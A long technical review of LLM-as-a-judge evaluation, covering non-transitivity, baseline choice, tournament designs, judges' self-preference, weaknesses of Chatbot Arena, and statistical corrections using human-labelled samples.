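In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo compare every pair among 20 models from AlpacaEval's leaderboard. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, twice per order. They then used each model in turn as the baseline, which gave 20 rankings from one judge.

Only four of the 20 models had the same rank in every ranking. On average, 61% of the models kept their position between any two rankings. Xu and colleagues conclude that rankings with a fixed baseline are unreliable, but counting positions exaggerates the instability. Swapping four separate pairs of neighbours would move eight of the 20 models, but the original and changed rankings would still have a Kendall's tau of 0.96.

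The researchers attribute the changes to non-transitivity, where a judge prefers A to B and B to C but doesn't prefer A to C. They found no such cycle in the overall win rates, so the rankings must differ because the sizes of the wins are inconsistent across pairs of models. A cycle appeared when they followed AlpacaEval's usual procedure of keeping only one judgment per instruction, with the two responses in random order. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. The three models have similar leaderboard win rates (26% to 30%), so small errors could have produced the cycle.

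Non-transitivity was more common on single instructions. For three closely matched models, GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 8.5% of instructions, compared with 4% when the models were far apart. None of the trios in this test included GPT-4 Turbo, so a preference for its own text can't be the cause. Most cases involved near-ties. The researchers treated any preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, so a judge that found A equal to B and B equal to C, but preferred A to C, counted as non-transitive. Without this rule, the 8.5% rate fell to 2.9%.

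Asking the judge to reason first made its verdicts depend less on the order of the answers, but it also raised the number of non-transitive instructions for the closely matched trio from 68 to 153 out of 805.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that non-transitivity is a weak indicator of how well a judge ranks. Under the Bradley-Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood of the data by the difference in strength between the two items, so a reversal between near-equals barely changes it. They had six models judge pairs of school texts and student essays that people had already rated. There were almost no true cycles. Nearly all violations came from trios in which the judge called two close pairs ties but separated the more distant pair.

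How often a judge committed violations only weakly predicted its agreement with the human ranking. Its consistency on pairs that were far apart predicted agreement much better, with a correlation of 0.90. Gemma-3-4B reversed its verdict on 78% of the school-text pairs when the order changed, yet ranked the texts about as well as GPT-5.4-nano, which reversed 22%. But people wrote all these texts, so the study can't show whether self-preference causes violations. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that close pairs matter more on leaderboards of similar models.

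### One discrepancy and three explanations

In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 Turbo's own answers tied with GPT-4o's at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo should therefore have beaten Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. In log-odds, the prediction is 0.75 and the result is 0.94, a difference of 0.19.

Xu and colleagues interpret this as non-transitivity, but self-preference could also be responsible, because GPT-4 Turbo was judging its own text in two of the three contests. For self-preference to explain the discrepancy, GPT-4 Turbo would have to favour its own text by 0.19 more against Opus than against GPT-4o. That could happen if GPT-4o's answers are harder for it to distinguish from its own. A constant bonus alone would raise GPT-4 Turbo's log-odds equally against GPT-4o and Opus, leaving no discrepancy. A family bonus for GPT-4o would also leave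 none, because it would reduce GPT-4 Turbo's lead over GPT-4o and increase GPT-4o's lead over Opus by the same amount.

A third possibility is that the judge is unbiased and transitive, and that the discrepancy comes from averaging over prompts. Suppose the contests went as follows on two equal halves of the benchmark:

| Contest | First half | Second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-4o | 59% | 41% | 50% |
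| GPT-4o against Opus | 40% | 96% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo against Opus | 49% | 94% | 72% |

The log-odds add up exactly within each half, yet the averages reproduce the published discrepancy.

The discrepancy may also be partly due to chance. If the judge had given one independent yes-or-no verdict per instruction in each contest, the standard error of the discrepancy would be about 0.13. The actual standard error is probably smaller, because the judge gave probabilities and the researchers averaged four of them.

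A single discrepancy isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. A better test would use every group of three among the 20 models, 171 of which include GPT-4 Turbo and 969 of which don't. If GPT-4 Turbo's preference for its own text varies with the opponent, the groups that include it should show larger discrepancies than similar groups that don't. Xu and colleagues report only the average over all groups. Having an unrelated judge repeat the contests would also help. But neither test could reveal a constant bonus, because it would be perfectly transitive.

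### What a round-robin tournament changes

Xu and colleagues' solution is a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other and a Bradley-Terry model turns all the results into one ranking. They compared this ranking and AlpacaEval's with Chatbot Arena's. The 20 models form 190 pairs, so Kendall's tau also gives the number of pairs in the same order as in the human ranking:

| Ranking | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the human order |
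|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 81.4% | 63.2% | 155 |
| Round-robin | 85.4% | 68.4% | 160 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 95.0% | 82.1% | 173 |
| Round-robin, length-controlled | 96.4% | 86.3% | 177 |

Length control put 18 more of AlpacaEval's pairs in the same order as the human ranking, and switching to a round-robin then added four. Even those four may not be due to the extra opponents, because the round-robin also used four judgments for each pair of answers, whereas AlpacaEval used one, and some of the gain could come from less noisy verdicts.

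In a round-robin, GPT-4 Turbo's own text appears in 19 of the 190 pairings instead of in every comparison. This limits the damage to the order of the challengers if the bonus varies between them. However, those 19 pairings are all the contests that GPT-4 Turbo plays, so its own score gets no such protection. If it gives its text a constant bonus s, then

log-odds(judge's model beats m) = (strength of judge's model + s) − (strength of m).

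The Bradley-Terry fit would overestimate the strength of the judge's model by exactly s and leave the other strengths unchanged. A round-robin with the same judge therefore doesn't correct the comparison between a challenger and the judge.

In the length-controlled rankings, GPT-4 Turbo rose from fourth on AlpacaEval to third in the round-robin, while Chatbot Arena's voters ranked it fifth. It led the fourth-placed model by only one Elo point, so its exact rank means little. But it led Opus by 50 points, or 0.29 in log-odds, whereas the voters put Opus four points ahead. Llama 3.1 405B, second in the human ranking, came sixth in the round-robin. OpenAI models took the top three places, which could reflect a preference for GPT-4 Turbo's own text, for the model family or for its style.

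The round-robin is also a rough test of the question about similar answers. The OpenAI challengers kept their places when GPT-4 Turbo was only one of 19 opponents. With length control, GPT-4o and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo stayed first and second, and GPT-4-0314 rose from eighth to seventh. They should have lost ground if they had done well on AlpacaEval because GPT-4 Turbo favoured its own text less against them. Any advantage these models had therefore probably came from the judge rather than the baseline, though there were only three challengers, and a small effect might not have changed their ranks.

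### Tournaments with fewer comparisons

Xu and colleagues also propose a cheaper tournament, SWIM, which borrows from Swiss-system chess, where players meet opponents with similar results. It adds a model in four steps:

1. The new model plays a random opponent on all the prompts.
2. The Bradley-Terry model estimates everyone's strength from the results so far.
3. The new model plays the opponent closest to it in estimated strength that it hasn't yet met.
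4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until it has played about log₂(M) opponents, where M is the number of models already ranked.

To add a model to a list of 20, SWIM compares it with five opponents instead of all 20. For a list of 100, it compares the new model with seven. Without length control, SWIM's rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena's almost exactly as well as the full round-robin's did.

SWIM usually compares a challenger with the judge's own text only if the two are close in strength. If the judge's bonus varies between opponents, that variation would mostly distort the scores of the strongest challengers, which are often closest together.

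Other evaluations use similar tournaments. *Auto-Arena* (2024) ranked nine models by pairing each with four opponents, and used the five highest-rated models as judges. *Decentralized Arena* (2025) finds a new model's approximate place by binary search, then compares it with its neighbours. Comparing all the pairs would have taken four times as many judgments. These methods save few comparisons when the list is short. *DR-Arena* (2026) used four Swiss-style rounds for six research agents, which took 12 pairings instead of the 15 in a round-robin.

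### Twenty-two baselines and five judges

Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran the largest study of baseline choice, comparing 22 models on the prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. The five judges were DeepSeek-V3, two sizes of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS model and two sizes of Qwen3, and together they made 866,250 comparisons. For each judge, the researchers ranked the models by their results against each baseline, then compared each ranking with the same judge's ranking from all pairs and with Chatbot Arena's human ranking.

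The strongest and weakest models were the worst baselines. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the ranking against OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, put 210 of the 231 model pairs in the same order as the all-pairs ranking (Kendall's tau 0.818). The ranking against Gemma 3 27B, a model from the middle of the field, matched on 226 pairs (tau 0.957). Kendall's tau with the human ranking ranged from 0.324 with o3 as the baseline (about 66% of pairs in the same order) to 0.581 with Qwen3 32B (about 79%).

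Comparing all pairs did not always match the human ranking better than using a single baseline did. DeepSeek-V3's all-pairs ranking had a tau of 0.495 with the human ranking, only slightly above the average of 0.480 for single baselines, and six of the 22 baselines scored higher than the all-pairs ranking. Picking the best baselines after seeing the results overstates how well they work, but a reasonable baseline seems to do almost as well as comparing all pairs.

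Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of baseline matters about as much as the choice of judge. When all pairs were used, the best and worst judges differed by 0.181 in their agreement with the human ranking. In the detailed results, the best and worst baselines differed by between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the judge. (The paper's summary gives slightly different figures.) This comparison tends to make the baseline look more important, because the gap between best and worst is usually larger among 22 baselines than among five judges. The standard deviations, which are a fairer measure, were between 0.04 and 0.07 across baselines and about 0.07 across judges, which still supports the conclusion.

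### Informative comparisons and sample size

A very strong baseline ranks challengers badly because it beats nearly all of them. According to DeepSeek-V3, o3 gave a better answer than every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. If two challengers both lose, the result says little about which of them is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measure how often a baseline separates challengers:

informativeness = (cases in which two challengers get different verdicts) / (prompts × pairs of challengers).

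The five-point scale helps, because one challenger can lose narrowly and another badly. If the judge could only name a winner, the measure could hardly exceed 50%, its value when half the challengers win and half lose on every prompt. For o3 it would be at most about 17%, since only a third of the prompts could separate anyone. These are some of the actual results with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge:

| Baseline | Informative | Tau with all-pairs ranking | Tau with human ranking |
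|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 61.1% | 0.948 | 0.486 |
| Qwen3 32B | 59.0% | 0.905 | 0.581 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.8% | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.9% | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| o3 | 45.5% | 0.818 | 0.324 |

Informativeness accounted for 59% of the variation in agreement with the all-pairs ranking. It was less closely linked to the human ranking, as the results for Qwen3 32B and o3 Mini show.

The number of informative comparisons also limits how small a difference a benchmark can detect. Suppose that when two challengers get different verdicts, the better one comes out ahead with probability p. For an 80% chance of detecting its lead with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of informative comparisons needed is about

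n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]².

For p = 55%, n is 617. Dividing by the share of informative comparisons gives 1,012 prompts with the best baseline, o3 Mini, and 1,372 with o3, but Arena-Hard v2.0 has only 750. A test that also uses the size of each win lowers the requirement for an average baseline from 1,143 prompts to 930, which is still more than the benchmark has. Detecting a larger difference takes far fewer prompts, between 251 and 341 for p = 60%.

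Leaderboard gaps are often smaller than that. If the judge only named winners and half the comparisons were informative, detecting the median gap of 1.09 points in AlpacaEval 2.0's top ten would take about 26,000 prompts. AlpacaEval's probabilities carry more information than plain verdicts, but its 805 prompts are probably still far too few.

This is a reason not to use the strongest model as the baseline, even if the judge has no self-preference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the experiment with 11 models on AlpacaEval's instructions, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. GPT-4 Turbo's preview version, presumably the benchmark's usual baseline, was the second-worst choice, with a tau of 0.782. Only Falcon 40B, a much weaker model, did worse, at 0.600. Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B both reached 0.964. Some of AlpacaEval 2.0's ranking errors would therefore probably remain even with an unrelated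 judge. The baseline is still in use. For example, *JudgeArena* (2026), an evaluation framework released in August, includes GPT-4 Turbo's answers as one of its ready-made baselines.

Self-preference can make a strong baseline even less informative. If two equally good challengers each truly beat the baseline 30% of the time, independently of each other, an unbiased judge that only names winners would have one win and the other lose on 42% of prompts. If the judge also wrote the baseline's answers and gives them a bonus of 0.4 in log-odds, each challenger wins only 22% of the time, and that share falls to 35%. With a weak baseline that the challengers truly beat 70% of the time, the same bonus would bring their win rate closer to 50% and raise the share from 42% to 48%.

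### When the judge and the baseline are nearly the same model

Qwen3 235B was both a judge and a baseline in this study. The judge was the instruct version and the baseline may have been a different release, so this comes close to a judge-as-baseline design without certainly being one. If self-judging badly damaged the ranking, Qwen3 235B should be an unusually poor baseline when it is also the judge:

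| Judge, with Qwen3 235B as baseline | Tau with all-pairs ranking | Judge's average over 22 baselines | Tau with human ranking | Judge's average over 22 baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.827 | 0.902 | 0.476 | 0.415 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.835 | 0.904 | 0.419 | 0.343 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.844 | 0.901 | 0.571 | 0.480 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.870 | 0.884 | 0.524 | 0.510 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.870 | 0.873 | 0.476 | 0.413 |

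There is little sign of this. The tau of 0.827 is the lowest in its column, but it differs from DeepSeek-V3's 0.844 by only two pairs of models. Agreement with the human ranking was above the judge's average, as it was for all four other judges. Using Qwen3 235B as both judge and baseline gave the second-best match with the human ranking of any baseline for that judge.

This is the closest to a direct test of how self-judging affects the ranking of challengers, and it suggests that the effect was small for this model. It doesn't show whether the scores were too low or whether Qwen3 235B unfairly beat its challengers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues have released their judgments, so other researchers could check whether Qwen3 235B gives its own answers a higher win rate than the other four judges give them.

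A different pattern appears when the judge and the baseline share a developer. Three of OpenAI's reasoning models were worse baselines with both GPT-OSS judges than with any of the others. The figures are again values of tau with each judge's own all-pairs ranking:

| Baseline | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3 235B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.662 | 0.766 | 0.818 | 0.801 | 0.818 |
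| o4 Mini | 0.766 | 0.835 | 0.896 | 0.948 | 0.913 |
| o3 Mini High | 0.784 | 0.810 | 0.913 | 0.948 | 0.913 |

The GPT-OSS judges may rate these three models more highly than the other judges do, which would make the models less informative baselines. A preference for related models could cause this, as could a better ability to recognise correct reasoning. The pattern doesn't extend to all of OpenAI's models, since o1 and GPT-4.5 were among the best baselines for both GPT-OSS judges. It is also less clear in the comparison with human rankings, where o3 Mini High was slightly above average as a baseline for both judges.

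### Weaker baselines

In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found that, for most of the strong judges, stronger baselines produced rankings that agreed less with Chatbot Arena's. They used each of 18 models as the baseline on the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard prompts. One of their judges, the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, was also one of the strongest baselines, so for that judge the effects of baseline strength and self-judging are mixed together. Self-judging can't explain the same trend for judges that weren't among the 18 baselines.

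Gao and colleagues found that baselines worked steadily less well the stronger they were, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that weak baselines did poorly too. The two results are compatible if a weak baseline becomes uninformative only when it is much weaker than the other models. Gao and colleagues chose models that ranked fairly high in Chatbot Arena, and none was as far behind as Falcon 40B was in the other study.

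Gao and colleagues' best judges matched Chatbot Arena's ranking about as closely with a single well-chosen baseline as when they judged all pairs. On the Arena-Hard prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's ranking had a Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's of 0.938 when it judged all pairs and 0.928 when it used only GPT-4-0314 as the baseline. GPT-4o did slightly better with the single baseline, while Llama 3.1 70B fell from 0.934 to 0.899. For a fixed number of judgments, the researchers recommend using more prompts rather than more comparisons per prompt.

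*Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that describes the voting site, uses a weak baseline in an appendix. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers to 350 prompts with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, in both orders, so the judge was no longer comparing answers with its own. But it was also given a reference answer that it had written after reading answers by GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4-0314 and Claude 1. If the judge prefers answers that resemble its own, the reference answer could bring that preference back, as could Arena-Hard's instruction to answer the prompt first.

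### Several baselines at once

A benchmark can also average results over several baselines. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used a strong baseline (GPT-4 Turbo), a medium one (Claude 3 Haiku) and a weak one (Llama 2 70B) on 1,024 tasks from real conversations. A challenger that loses to GPT-4 Turbo on most tasks can still distinguish itself against the other two. One of the three baselines, GPT-4 Turbo, was also the judge.

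This dilutes self-preference less than it might seem to. Suppose GPT-4 Turbo and a challenger are equally good, and both truly beat Haiku 70% of the time and Llama 90% of the time. With a bonus of 0.4 for GPT-4 Turbo's text, their win rates would be:

| Model | Against GPT-4 Turbo | Against Haiku | Against Llama | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0% | 77.7% | 93.1% | 73.6% |
| Challenger | 40.1% | 70.0% | 90.0% | 66.7% |

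The challenger loses points in only one of its three contests, but GPT-4 Turbo gains points in its other two. The gap between these equally good models is 6.9 points, compared with 9.9 when GPT-4 Turbo is the only baseline, mainly because a win rate that is already high has less room to rise.

For top-ranking models, *WildBench*'s pairwise scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena's ratings, compared with 0.91 for Arena-Hard and 0.89 for length-controlled AlpacaEval. The extra baselines may have helped, but Lin and colleagues also used different tasks, gave the judge a checklist for each task, and counted narrow wins by much longer answers as ties.

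Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested the number of baselines separately. With one random baseline, the average tau with the all-pairs ranking was 0.92, and it rose as they added more. But going from one random baseline to all 22 can add at most 0.08, less than the 0.10 an evaluator loses by choosing o3 instead of a random model. Avoiding extreme baselines therefore helps more than adding baselines, and it requires no extra comparisons.

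They suggest checking candidate baselines in a small pilot. With verdicts on just ten prompts, the estimated informativeness of the 22 baselines correlated at 0.86 or higher with the full results, even with only three challengers. A baseline also has to be replaced as models improve, since a model in the middle of one group may be near the bottom of the next.

Many evaluations need no separate baseline. Comparing three models with one another takes three comparisons per prompt, the same number as comparing each with an outside baseline. Researchers who want to know whether a new training method improves on an existing one can compare the two resulting models directly. The judge then doesn't evaluate its own text, although it may still favour whichever model writes more like it.

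## Human votes, human-written answers and human-labelled samples

Changing the judge, the baseline or the statistics still leaves a language model deciding which answer is better. Evaluators can instead use people's votes as the standard for a ranking, which mainly tests the order of the models. They can have people write the answers that models compete against, which removes the judge's own text from the baseline. They can also have people label a small sample, which can correct the level of the judge's scores.

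### What a high correlation with Chatbot Arena can hide

A rank correlation with Chatbot Arena can't show whether a benchmark's scores are too high or too low, because it depends only on the order of the models. It can also be very high when one model is several places off. Suppose a benchmark ranks 38 models in the same order as human voters, except that it moves its own judge from fifth place to first. Spearman's rho would still be 0.998. Dubois and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 for length-controlled AlpacaEval, also with 38 models, so the benchmark could still unfairly rank the judge above its closest competitors.

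A correlation computed on the scores themselves wouldn't reveal a constant bonus either, because subtracting the same amount from every challenger's log-odds leaves an ordinary correlation coefficient unchanged.

Arena's scores do contain information about levels, because a gap between two models converts into a win rate:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

In the round-robin study of 20 AlpacaEval models, Arena's voters put Claude 3 Opus four rating points ahead of GPT-4 Turbo, which converts to a 50.6% win rate for Opus. On AlpacaEval, Opus's length-controlled score is 40.4%, which is 0.41 lower in log-odds. Self-preference could explain the gap, but Arena's voters also write different prompts and have different tastes.

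A fuller check would compare every challenger's log-odds on the benchmark with its Arena gap to the baseline. If the judge gave its own text a constant log-odds bonus of 0.4, challengers that voters consider equal to the baseline would score near −0.4 instead of zero.

A high correlation can mislead even about the order of the models if they differ widely in ability. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues tested judges on pairs of systems closer in capability, as systems usually are during model development. Every judge's correlation with human judgments was low when the systems performed similarly.

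Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge that agrees with people on a share r of cases can still misstate a model's score by as much as 1 − r, because all its errors may favour the same side. With 85% agreement, the score could be off by 15 points in either direction, so the judge could rank two models in the wrong order even if their true scores were almost 30 points apart. In practice, errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but the agreement rate doesn't show by how much.

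### Weaknesses in the votes

*Chatbot Arena* reports that about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes on the site by January 2024, and that 77% of the conversations were in English. Dubois and colleagues warn that such voters may reward surface features and pay less attention to qualities that are hard to check, such as factual accuracy. Style control removes only part of that preference.

Developers can also influence the ranking. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million contests involving 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before its Llama 4 release.

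Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest of 27 would be about 20 points too high on average. That would raise a win rate of 50% to 52.9%. If the versions differ, the company also gains by finding the one that voters like best, which may not be the most accurate.

The same companies also receive more training data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In their experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%.

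That result weakens Arena as a check on Arena-Hard, whose prompts come from the same site. A model trained on Arena data can rise in both rankings, and their agreement would then reflect that training as well as quality. If OpenAI's models benefited more than others, the human ranking would be biased towards them, as would the ranking from a GPT-4 Turbo judge that favoured its own family.

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcing it, although its official list of retired models contained only 47. A retired model's score depends on the opponents and prompts it had before it was retired, but the Bradley-Terry model assumes that strengths stay comparable across all contests. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits models to Arena. They disclose that Cohere had complained about how rarely its own model appeared.

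### Professionals' work as the baseline

OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses people as both judges and baseline. Professionals in 44 occupations turned their own work into tasks, each with a finished product such as a document or spreadsheet. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by models and professionals, spending over an hour on each comparison.

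Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models tested. The experts judged 47.6% of its work to be at least as good as the professional's. This figure counts a tie as a full success, so it isn't directly comparable with a win rate that counts a tie as half. But the figure is easy to interpret, and no model's bias toward its own text can affect it.

The experts may still have recognised some of the models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

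Because expert grading is slow, OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues code each verdict as 1 for the model, 0 for the professional and 0.5 for a tie, and measure agreement on a piece of work as

agreement = 1 − |expert's verdict − grader's verdict|.

On average, the grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The grader agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that models favour their own answers.

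The measure can't confirm that explanation, because it ignores the direction of the disagreement. A grader that wrongly favours a model 17 times in 100 and wrongly favours the professional 17 times gets the same agreement as one that wrongly favours the model 34 times. Capable models also produce closer contests, on which experts agree less with each other. Averaging the grader's verdict minus the expert's for each model would show whether the grader overrates OpenAI's work. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend expert grading and don't treat the automated grader as a full substitute.

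### When a model judges human writing

Using human-written answers as the baseline while keeping a model as the judge creates a different problem, because the judge may favour models' answers over human ones. In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and two Llama 3.1 models compare models' answers with human-written ones. All four strongly preferred the models' answers. This doesn't prove bias, because the models' answers may have been better and people didn't vote on the same pairs.

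Żatuchin's re-analysis, described earlier, does include people's choices. The five language models preferred GPT-4 Turbo's product descriptions to human-written ones more strongly than people did, by 1.8 to 3.5 in log-odds. This difference is several times the bonus of 0.4 in the earlier worked examples.

The next table shows how a bonus of 1.8 for machine-written text would affect a leaderboard with a human baseline. The judge adds another 0.4 to its own answers.

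| Challenger | Win rate with human judges | Win rate with the model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 85.8% |
| B | 55% | 88.1% |
| The judge's own model | 50% | 90.0% |

A and B stay in the right order, but the gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 2.3, and the judge's own model overtakes B. If the judge's text had been the baseline, the three scores would have been 40.1%, 45.0% and 50.0%. The order would still have been wrong in the same way, but the errors in the scores themselves would have been much smaller. A human baseline therefore needs human judges, or at least a judge without a strong preference for machine-written text.

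### Human answers as a guide for the judge

Lyu and colleagues found a better use for human-written answers. In their benchmark, HREF, the judge still compares two models' answers but can also use a human-written answer to the same request as a reference. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, and the baseline, Llama 3.1 405B, belong to the same model family.

To test the guide, the researchers collected four human verdicts on each of 1,752 pairs of answers. They compared the judge's verdict with the majority verdict of every group of three people among the four, then averaged the results. For the human figure, they compared each person's verdict with those of the other three.

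| Judge | Agreement without a human answer | Agreement with a human answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.8% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.2% | 67.9% |
| Smallest Llama 3.1 model | 58.7% | 56.8% |
| One person | 67.0% | Not tested |

The benefit depends on the task. For Llama 3.1 70B, agreement rose from 64.8% to 73.0% on questions about a supplied text, but fell from 65.3% to 62.5% on brainstorming, where one person's ideas are a poor guide to the value of someone else's. HREF therefore uses whichever method worked best for each kind of task, which brings agreement to 69.4%. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the methods using the same data on which they measured agreement.

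Human-written reference answers also worked better than GPT-4 Turbo's for all the language-model judges. Using human answers avoids the problem of a judge consulting a reference answer that it wrote itself.

HREF's leaderboard shows how hard it is to recognise self-preference from scores. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, scores highest, at 49.8%, followed by Mistral Large at 47.6%, although HREF treats them as tied for first. For open questions and fact-checking, HREF picks the answer whose text embedding is closer to the human answer's, instead of using a language model as the judge. Llama leads Mistral on both, by 84.3% to 58.8% on open questions. On the nine kinds of task that Llama judges, Mistral scores higher on five, including brainstorming, creative generation and summarisation. Llama's first place is therefore weak evidence of self-preference, although its verdicts on the other four may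 still be biased.

### Correcting the judge with a labelled sample

If people label a random sample of the contests that a judge has marked, an evaluator can measure the judge's average error and subtract it. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, apply a method of this kind called prediction-powered inference to model evaluation. In its simplest form,

estimate = (judge's win rate on N unlabelled pairs) + (average of human verdict − judge's verdict on n labelled pairs).

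Suppose the judge gives a challenger a win rate of 40% on 800 unlabelled pairs. People and the judge both mark another 200 pairs, with these results:

| | Judge picks the challenger | Judge picks the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| People pick the challenger | 58 | 38 |
| People pick the baseline | 22 | 82 |

People favour the challenger on 96 pairs and the judge favours it on 80, a difference of 8 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 40% + 8% = 48%.

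The correction adds uncertainty because it comes from only 200 pairs. As Dorner and colleagues show, the variance of the estimate is

Var(judge's verdict)/N + Var(human verdict − judge's verdict)/n.

Here the variance is 0.24/800 + 0.2936/200, or 0.00177, which gives a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. The 200 human verdicts alone would also give 48%, with a standard error of 3.5 points. The full correction is less precise than using the human verdicts alone because the judge disagrees with people on 60 of the 200 pairs.

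A refined version called PPI++ solves this by taking a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the human-only one. The best weight on the corrected estimate is

λ = Cov(human verdict, judge's verdict) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(judge's verdict)],

which is 0.33 in this example.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 800 pairs | 40% | 1.7 points | 36.6% to 43.4% |
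| People alone, 200 pairs | 48% | 3.5 points | 41.1% to 54.9% |
| Full correction | 48% | 4.2 points | 39.8% to 56.2% |
| Weighted correction | 48% | 3.3 points | 41.5% to 54.5% |

If the judge were also the baseline, its verdicts alone would suggest that the challenger had clearly lost. But the corrected interval includes 50%, so the two models may be equally good. The evaluator doesn't need to know whether self-preference, length or shared mistakes caused the error, because the 8 points include the effects of all three.

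The labelled pairs must be a random sample of the benchmark, or at least resemble it. If people labelled only coding prompts, and the judge favoured its own text mainly on essays, the correction would be too small. Boyeau and colleagues offer a version of the correction that adjusts for known differences between the labelled pairs and the benchmark.

A correction measured for one challenger may also be wrong for another. In the example, the judge recognises 60% of the challenger's wins and 79% of the baseline's. Call these rates q₁ and q₀. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that such a judge overstates scores below

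(1 − q₀) / (2 − q₀ − q₁)

and understates scores above it. The threshold here is about 35%. With the same error rates, a weak challenger that people would prefer 20% of the time would get 29% from the judge. Adding the 8 points measured for the stronger challenger would make this error worse. The evaluator could correct with the two error rates instead, but as Fiedler warns, those may also differ between models.

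The labels can be fairly cheap. HREF's annotators spent about three minutes on each verdict and earned $16 an hour, so 200 verdicts would cost about $160 in pay. But GDPval's experts took over an hour per comparison, and at that pace 200 verdicts would take more than 200 hours.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Adding more automatic verdicts can't make up for a judge that often disagrees with people. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts, a judge can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most

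1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. This holds for any unbiased method that treats the prompts alike, however many verdicts the judge provides. In the worked example, ρ is 0.40, so the 200 labels are worth at most 238. With 800 automatic verdicts, they are worth 229.

Tests on real data give similar gains. Boyeau and colleagues took 16,000 Arena contests between 20 models, hid most of the human votes, and used GPT-4o mini to judge all the contests. Their version of the method fits Bradley-Terry strengths to the judge's verdicts and uses the remaining votes to correct the fit. This gave as much precision as 20% to 25% more human votes would have. With other judges, the gain was 20% to 35%.

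Dorner and colleagues' main result is that a judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed if it agrees with the true verdict no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly. The judge could have accepted five of the ten wrong answers and rejected five right ones. Half its rejections would then be mistaken despite its 90% accuracy, and adding its grades to the human labels would give only as much precision as having 1.25 times as many human labels.

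This condition rarely holds for a win rate near 50%, because almost any useful judge agrees with people more than half the time, but the general formula still applies. If the true win rate is 50% and the judge is unbiased, its verdicts must match people's on more than 85% of pairs to double the value of the labels. In GDPval, two experts agreed only 71% of the time, so a judge seems unlikely to match an individual expert's verdicts that often on such tasks.

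When Dorner and colleagues tested GPT-4's verdicts against expert votes from MT-Bench, the question set used by Zheng and colleagues, the gain stayed below a factor of two for all six models. On multiple-choice questions, the gain from yes-or-no verdicts exceeded two only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped somewhat, which is encouraging for AlpacaEval, whose judge already gives probabilities.

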